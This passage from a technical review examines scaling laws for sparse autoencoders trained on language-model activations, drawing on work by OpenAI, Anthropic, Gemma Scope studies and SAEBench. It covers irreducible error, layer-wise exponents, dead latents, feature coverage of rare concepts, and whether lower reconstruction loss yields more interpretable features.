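The law holds only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions $d$. As $k$ approaches $d$, reconstruction becomes trivial, because an SAE can learn the $k$ directions along which activations vary most and keep them active. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues saw such densely active latents begin to appear around $k = 256$. At $k = 512$ they were common, the error trends bent, and adding latents helped much less.

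### Why some error remains

The irreducible term improved the fits, but it surprised Gao and colleagues at first because a large enough SAE can reconstruct any activation. A language model's loss, by contrast, cannot reach zero because text is partly unpredictable.

They suggest that activations are a mixture of components with more and less structure, and that error on the less structured ones falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. They tested this on the extreme case, pure noise, by training SAEs on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Error fell with dictionary size $n$ as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ for real GPT-2 small activations. Doubling the dictionary removes under 3% of the error on noise and about 16% on real activations. Halving the error on noise would take a dictionary more than 30 million times larger.

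A component that shrinks this slowly looks constant over any range that people can test. If this explanation is right, the "irreducible" error does shrink, but too slowly to matter. The experiment shows that noise could produce the bend in the curve, but not that GPT-4's activations contain much noise.

OpenAI's two fits give different values for the constant. It is 0.09 in the compute law but at least 0.16 in the joint law for every $k$ from 32 to 512. A run with limited compute cannot reach a lower error than a converged run with unlimited latents at the same $k$, so the two constants cannot both be the true minimum error.

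Koriagin and colleagues report a more recent fit at $k = 32$, for Llama-3.1 8B. Explained variance levels off at 0.760, which leaves an error of 0.24, close to the 0.20 for GPT-4. The exponents differ much more, at 0.486 for Llama and 0.163 for GPT-4. Halving the removable error would take about four times as many latents for Llama and about 70 times as many for GPT-4. Some of this difference may come from the fitting, because the Llama dictionaries span only a factor of eight in size, and over such a short range a steep curve with a high floor looks much like a shallow curve with a low floor.

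### Larger language models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also held $k$ at 32 and varied the size of the language model. Larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error less. A plausible reason is that a more capable model represents more concepts and has more of them active at once, while the SAE still has only 32 latents per token to describe them.

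Similarly, Koriagin and colleagues found that with 32k latents on layers near the middle, explained variance reached 0.796 for Qwen3-1.7B but only 0.743 for Qwen3-8B. A curve fitted to a small model will therefore overestimate the explained variance for a large one.

### Other layers

OpenAI's coefficients for GPT-4 come from a single layer, and results vary by layer. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that error was lowest in the early layers and rose until near the end, where it dropped. The early layers also needed noticeably more tokens to converge. For Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues got the lowest explained variance in the middle of the model, at 0.681 in layer 15, compared with 0.713 in layer 5 and 0.697 in layer 25.

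In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher and colleagues measured 844 Gemma Scope SAEs and fitted a separate law to every layer of two models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers). Their formula is OpenAI's joint law without the irreducible term, which leaves four coefficients to fit per layer.

They dropped that term because most layers have SAEs of only two sizes (16k and 65k latents for the 2B model, 16k and 128k for the 9B model). Two points are too few to distinguish a shallow curve from a steep one that is flattening out.

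The exponent for dictionary size at $k = 50$ varied with depth. It was high at the input, dipped in the middle layers, peaked about five sixths of the way through and fell at the end. In the 2B model, three layers had SAEs of more than two sizes, and their exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Doubling the dictionary therefore cuts the error by 8% at the layer with the lowest exponent and by 15% at the layer with the highest.

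Zaher and colleagues note that the peak is within about 0.03 of GPT-4's exponent of 0.181 at the same relative depth. But the GPT-4 exponent describes only the removable error, while theirs describes the total error. OpenAI's law gives an exponent of only about 0.10 when calculated their way, from the slope of total error between 16k and 65k latents. The apparent agreement between the two models is therefore partly due to the difference in how the exponents were fitted.

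### Can the shape of the activations predict the exponent?

Activations do not fill the space available to them. If they lie near a curved surface, like a rolled-up sheet of paper in a room, two properties of that surface should affect an SAE's error. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move along the surface (two for the paper), and curvature is how quickly it bends away from a flat approximation. Zaher and colleagues estimated both from 50,000 activations per layer and measured the SAEs' errors on separate text.

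Curvature alone explained most of the variation in the exponent between layers, with an $R^2$ of 0.98 in the 2B model and 0.93 in the 9B model. This is weaker evidence for the role of curvature than the $R^2$ values alone would imply, because neighbouring layers are alike and smooth functions of depth also fit well. A flexible curve in depth reached an $R^2$ of 0.99 in both models.

Zaher and colleagues therefore held out blocks of consecutive layers, dropped the layers next to each block from the training data, and predicted the exponents inside the block. A negative $R^2$ means the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

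| Predictor | $R^2$ on held-out blocks, 2B | $R^2$ on held-out blocks, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Curvature and intrinsic dimension | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The cubic was the best of the five depth-only models in both cases. Polynomials extrapolate badly, so they are easy to beat, but 0.83 and 0.96 are high scores even without that comparison. The relationship also held across the two models. A regression on curvature fitted to the 2B model predicted the 9B exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and one fitted to the 9B model predicted the 2B exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

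In real models the two properties rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces to vary them independently. On each surface they trained SAEs with $k = 32$ and 256 to 4,096 latents, using the same stopping rule. Their regressions use only the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, because 32 active latents are enough to capture both the flat part and the bending of surfaces with fewer dimensions.

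Intrinsic dimension explained most of the variation in how fast error fell with dictionary size ($R^2$ of 0.82, against 0.09 for curvature). Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest dictionary size ($R^2$ of 0.51, against 0.23 for intrinsic dimension). The SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces with almost no error.

In Gemma, curvature was the best predictor of the exponent, which seems to contradict this. Much of the difference arises because the fitted formula lacked an irreducible term. When error flattens out near a floor, fitting a formula without a floor gives a low exponent. Zaher and colleagues could fit the full law at six layers, three in each model. In the 2B model, the exponent for removable error stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 at all three layers, so those layers differed mainly in their floors.

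Within each of the two models, the fitted floors for the three layers rank in the same order as curvature and intrinsic dimension. Three layers would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence even though both models agree.

Zaher and colleagues also argue that curvature would leave some error at a fixed small $k$ even with unlimited latents. This seems to conflict with the infinite dictionary that reconstructs everything with a single active latent. With more latents, each one can cover a smaller, flatter patch of the surface. But on a surface with $d$ dimensions, halving the width of the patches takes $2^d$ times as many of them. The six layers have intrinsic dimensions of roughly 15 to 26, so this would take 33,000 or more times as many patches. Like noise, curvature could therefore leave error that a large enough dictionary would remove in principle, but that no practical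 dictionary could.

All of these fits depend on how long the SAEs were trained. If the number of tokens needed grows as $n^{0.65}$, as it does for GPT-4, and 4 billion were enough at 16k latents, a million latents would need about 60 billion, not the 16 billion that Google DeepMind used. Undertraining raises the error of the largest dictionaries, which biases the fitted exponents downward and the fitted error floors upward. For a large SAE at a new layer, a fresh sweep over at least three dictionary sizes, all trained equally close to convergence, would be a better guide than coefficients borrowed from GPT-4 or Gemma.

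## Whether lower loss gives better features

Researchers can use a scaling law to reach a low loss, but their goal is latents that a person can interpret. Anthropic treats loss as a proxy for interpretability because Templeton and colleagues observed that SAEs with low losses at an L1 coefficient of 5 tended to have interpretable latents, with fewer active per token and fewer dead. If this holds in general, lowering the loss improves the dictionary, and choosing hyperparameters becomes an ordinary optimisation problem.

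There is little published evidence that lower loss gives better features. Templeton and colleagues found 100 random latents significantly more interpretable than 100 random neurons, but testing the effect of loss would require comparing SAEs with different losses. Anthropic's April 2024 update warned that the link between loss and usefulness "may break down at sufficient scale", which is where people most want to use a scaling law. Even if the link holds, loss can only rank SAEs trained with the same L1 coefficient.

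Anthropic reported a counterexample in its February 2024 update, after replacing the L1 penalty with a tanh penalty, which does not shrink large activations. The new SAEs recovered more of the language model's performance at a given number of active latents, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced the problem to latents that were active far too often, some of them more than 10% of the time, and could not fix it by tuning the penalty. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe used a tanh penalty again, this time with JumpReLU. Even if better metrics go with better latents within one training recipe, they can mislead in comparisons between recipes.

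### Dead latents

Some latents in a large SAE never activate. Both Anthropic and OpenAI call a latent dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens.

| SAE | Total latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 1M | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 4M | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 34M | 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |
| GPT-4, 16M | 16.8 million | 7% | 15.6 million |

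OpenAI's SAE is half the size of Anthropic's largest but has more live latents. The language models and layers differ, so the comparison is rough.

According to Anthropic's February update, the L1 penalty kills latents before they find a useful direction. A latent that does not help the reconstruction still adds to the penalty whenever it activates, so training lowers its activation until it stops activating. After that it gets no gradient and cannot recover. In a TopK SAE, a latent that never makes the top $k$ also gets no gradient. When Gao and colleagues took no countermeasures, up to 90% of the latents died in a 2-million-latent SAE for GPT-2 small.

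Two changes made most of the difference. OpenAI started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction, so that the latent initially read from the same direction it wrote to. It also added an auxiliary loss called AuxK. If $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the error that the active latents leave behind, AuxK takes the dead latents that respond most strongly to the input, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build a reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ of that error. Training then minimises

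$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\|\mathbf{e} - \hat{\mathbf{e}}\|^2$$

The second term gives dead latents a gradient towards reconstructing what the live ones miss, and it adds only about 10% to the compute. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe already included the matched initialisation, and fewer than 1% of latents died in the runs it was based on. The recipe was evidently not enough to keep dead latents rare in an autoencoder with 34 million latents.

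Dead latents make plans based on an SAE's nominal size unreliable. They still take up compute, so a fully live SAE with 12 million latents would have used about a third as much compute per token as the one with 34 million. If the share of dead latents grows with size, a curve fitted to small, mostly live SAEs will also overestimate how much a large one lowers the loss.

Counting only live latents is better, but the count may still include useless latents and leave out some that seem dead because they rarely activate. A latent that activates on average once every 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of that size.

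### OpenAI's four measures

Gao and colleagues tried to measure quality more directly, using four measures that all generally improved as the dictionary grew. This supports the idea that bigger SAEs with lower error are better, though most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 small.

Their measure of downstream loss is how much worse a language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. When the number of active latents was fixed, downstream loss closely followed a power law in reconstruction error, so reconstruction error was a good proxy for downstream loss in this case.

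The result was less impressive in absolute terms, since GPT-4's language-modelling loss with the 16-million-latent SAE in place only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On a more common scale, where zeroing the activations scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%, the same SAE scored 98.2%. Even a poor reconstruction scores well on this scale, because zeroing the residual stream severely damages the model.

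A second measure uses 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or the language of a text. For each task, Gao and colleagues trained a simple probe on every latent separately and kept the best result. As $k$ increased, scores first rose and then fell. The researchers call this measure quite noisy, and it relies on their ability to guess which features a model should have.

"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" explains latents using Neuron to Graph, a method that needs little compute and describes each latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. The patterns were meant to be both necessary and sufficient for the latent to activate. An earlier automated method had given a high score to the explanation "stop" for a unit that responded only to the ends of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Such mistakes become more serious as dictionaries grow and latents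 get more specific. Latents were easiest to explain in SAEs with large dictionaries and few active latents.

Their last measure, ablation sparsity, is based on how widely switching off one latent changes the model's predictions for the next tokens. The effective share of predictions affected was 10–14% for latents and 60% for individual residual-stream channels. Effects became more concentrated as $k$ increased, but the trend reversed at $k = 512$.

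Raising $k$ therefore makes latents harder to explain but concentrates their effects, and it improves probe results only up to a point. No value of $k$ is best on all four measures, regardless of reconstruction error.

An SAE can also score well on these measures without having good features. The infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ would have a perfect downstream loss, although its latents have no structure. It would also do very well on the probes, which use each latent's value before TopK is applied. With latents pointing in every direction, one of them would match the best linear probe for any task. Some of the improvement with dictionary size may therefore come from having more latents to choose from.

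Gao and colleagues also combined two measures. They used the token-pattern explanations to predict each latent's activations, rebuilt GPT-2 small's activations from the predictions, and measured downstream loss. An SAE does well on this test only if its latents are explainable and account for the model's behaviour. Larger and sparser SAEs did better, and the explanations captured more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens could. But for GPT-4, many of the latents' activations did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

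### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. To see which concepts get a latent, they took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name occurred in text like the SAE's training data. They then gave Sonnet each name, had it explain the five most active latents, and asked a human rater whether any explanation identified the concept.

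The three SAEs nearly always had a latent for common concepts but seldom for rare ones. In all three, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the 34-million-latent SAE, that is a little less than one token in 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need around a billion live latents for an even chance.

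If an SAE must also see each concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would then take 83 times as much data and nearly 7,000 times the compute. In OpenAI's experiments, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew more slowly, as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. That doesn't rule out proportional growth in the data needed to learn every concept, because rare concepts contribute so little to the average loss that it can level off before the SAE has learned them.

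A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Additional latents may also split an existing concept instead of adding a new one. The 1M SAE had one San Francisco latent, while the 4M SAE had two more specific ones and the 34M SAE had eleven that were more specific still. But the larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the 1M SAE.

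### When extra latents find few new features

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* gives a simple account of how learning rarer features could produce a scaling law. Suppose that feature $i$ is either present or absent, and is present on a fraction $p_i$ of tokens. Each occurrence costs 1 if the feature has no latent, and a smaller sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. The best use of $N$ latents is to give one to each of the $N$ most common features, and the loss is

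$$L(N) = \lambda \sum_{i \le N} p_i + \sum_{i > N} p_i$$

If frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the second sum is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. As the dictionary grows, the loss then falls as a power law towards a constant, and each decrease comes from learning a new feature, which is what researchers want from a larger dictionary.

Some features, such as the day of the week, may vary around a circle, and an SAE can cover the circle with many latents that each respond to a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling a little as they added latents, until it levelled off after dozens.

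Suppose instead that every feature is like this, and that giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. The best allocation balances the gain from one more latent across all features:

$$\beta\, p_i\, n_i^{-\beta-1} = \text{constant}, \quad \text{so} \quad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

When $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$ and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, as before. When $\beta < \alpha$, common features keep absorbing latents, so the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$ and the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, using ten times as many latents yields only about five times as many features.

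In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$, the most common feature was curved and could absorb latents indefinitely, while every other feature needed only one. Out of 100 million latents, the simulated SAE used about 97 million on the curved feature and found only 3 million features. According to the formula with $\beta = 0.05$, the 97-millionth latent on the curved feature lowers the loss by about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, in units where the most common feature has frequency 1. A latent for a new feature lowers the loss by less than that once the feature's frequency rank passes about 2.9 million.

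The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell which case applies from a straight line on a log-log plot. Anthropic's results on rare concepts do not distinguish the two cases either. By the same derivation, the frequency of the rarest feature found should fall as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the good case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the bad one. Anthropic's thresholds fell roughly as $1/N$, which fits the good case if $\alpha$ is small and the bad case if $\beta$ is small.

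The evidence from Michaud, Gorton and McGrath is mixed. SAEs trained on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a $\beta$ of about 0.05, and the loss on higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often latents activate in two Gemma Scope SAEs, which would mean the bad case. But that estimate looks mistaken, because the activation frequencies fell with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 against rank, and under the paper's formula the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$. That would make $\alpha$ negative and suggest the good case. Latent frequencies may also be a poor guide to feature frequencies.

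The best evidence against the problem comes from a test on a more realistic shape, whose points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be stronger or weaker. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for the positive direction and one for the negative. Real SAEs also show few signs of tiling. Latents that tile a low-dimensional feature should have near-identical neighbours, but in Gemma Scope only 10 to 100 latents per SAE had them, and only in some SAEs. In the one SAE the researchers examined, those neighbours were all dead. An image model's SAE had many more close neighbours, though some may simply be duplicates. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs have this problem.

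### Too few active latents

Depending on its sparsity, an SAE can also have low error without having good latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from known features to check whether an SAE had recovered them. One model had 50 features with various correlations, and an average of 11 were active at once. An SAE with 11 active latents learned all 50 features correctly, but one with only five active latents mixed several features into each latent.

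Mixing features lowers the reconstruction error. If two features often occur together and the SAE can use only one latent for them, adding some of the second feature to the first one's latent recovers part of what would otherwise be lost. If they seldom occur together, the SAE subtracts some of the second feature instead. The SAE that mixed features had an error of 2.73, while one built from the true features, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

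A good starting point does not prevent this mixing. In a smaller model with five features, two of them active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution, but it drifted away when allowed an average of 1.8 active latents. They also proved that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error when too few latents are active. Too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents stayed correct. Starting with too many and gradually reducing the number worked, whereas SAEs that started with too few never fully recovered.

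Nobody knows how many latents should be active for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions as a guide, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions. In the toy model, this similarity was lowest at the true sparsity. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and sparse probing performance also peaked near 200. In Gemma, the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range above that, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one.

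Many open SAEs have fewer than 100 active latents per token, and much of the scaling work has used 32 or 50. The right number may differ between models and layers, but if those values are too low, the fitted curves describe how efficiently SAEs learn mixtures of features. A bigger training budget would not fix this, because mixing features lowers the reconstruction error.

### Do the gains carry over to practical tasks?

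*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types on eight measures, ranging from reconstruction to removing unwanted knowledge from a model. It found that improvements in reconstruction at a given sparsity "do not reliably translate" into better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from general to specific, reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best alternatives but did better on several tests of how cleanly latents separate concepts.

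As dictionary size grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved for every type of SAE. Feature absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most types also got worse at spurious correlation removal, a test that trains a biased classifier and checks whether switching off a few latents removes the bias. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that general latents split into too many specific ones. But every SAE trained on the same amount of data, so the larger ones were further from convergence, which may explain some of the decline.

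Some of these tests have since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the benchmark's measures, including spurious correlation removal and the related targeted probe perturbation. With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as SAEs trained longer. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal scores were negatively correlated with the SAEs' true quality when many latents were switched off. Chanin, who also co-authored SAEBench, recommends dropping both tests.

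That weakens the case that larger dictionaries separate concepts less well. The remaining evidence comes mainly from absorption, a measure the audit did not cover. The case for Matryoshka SAEs is less affected because they also scored well on sparse probing and on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about a subject without changing others. RAVEL's disentanglement score varied little between repeated evaluations of the same SAE.

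Even the sounder measures are too imprecise for choosing between similar SAEs. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants with three random seeds each, and only seven of 34 metrics differed reliably between the variants. Four of those were reconstruction metrics. The others were RAVEL's disentanglement score and two versions of a probing test that uses 113 datasets instead of the original five. Reconstruction error separated the SAEs most clearly, which makes it easy to fit curves to, but in the toy model with 50 features it was clearly lower for the wrong SAE.
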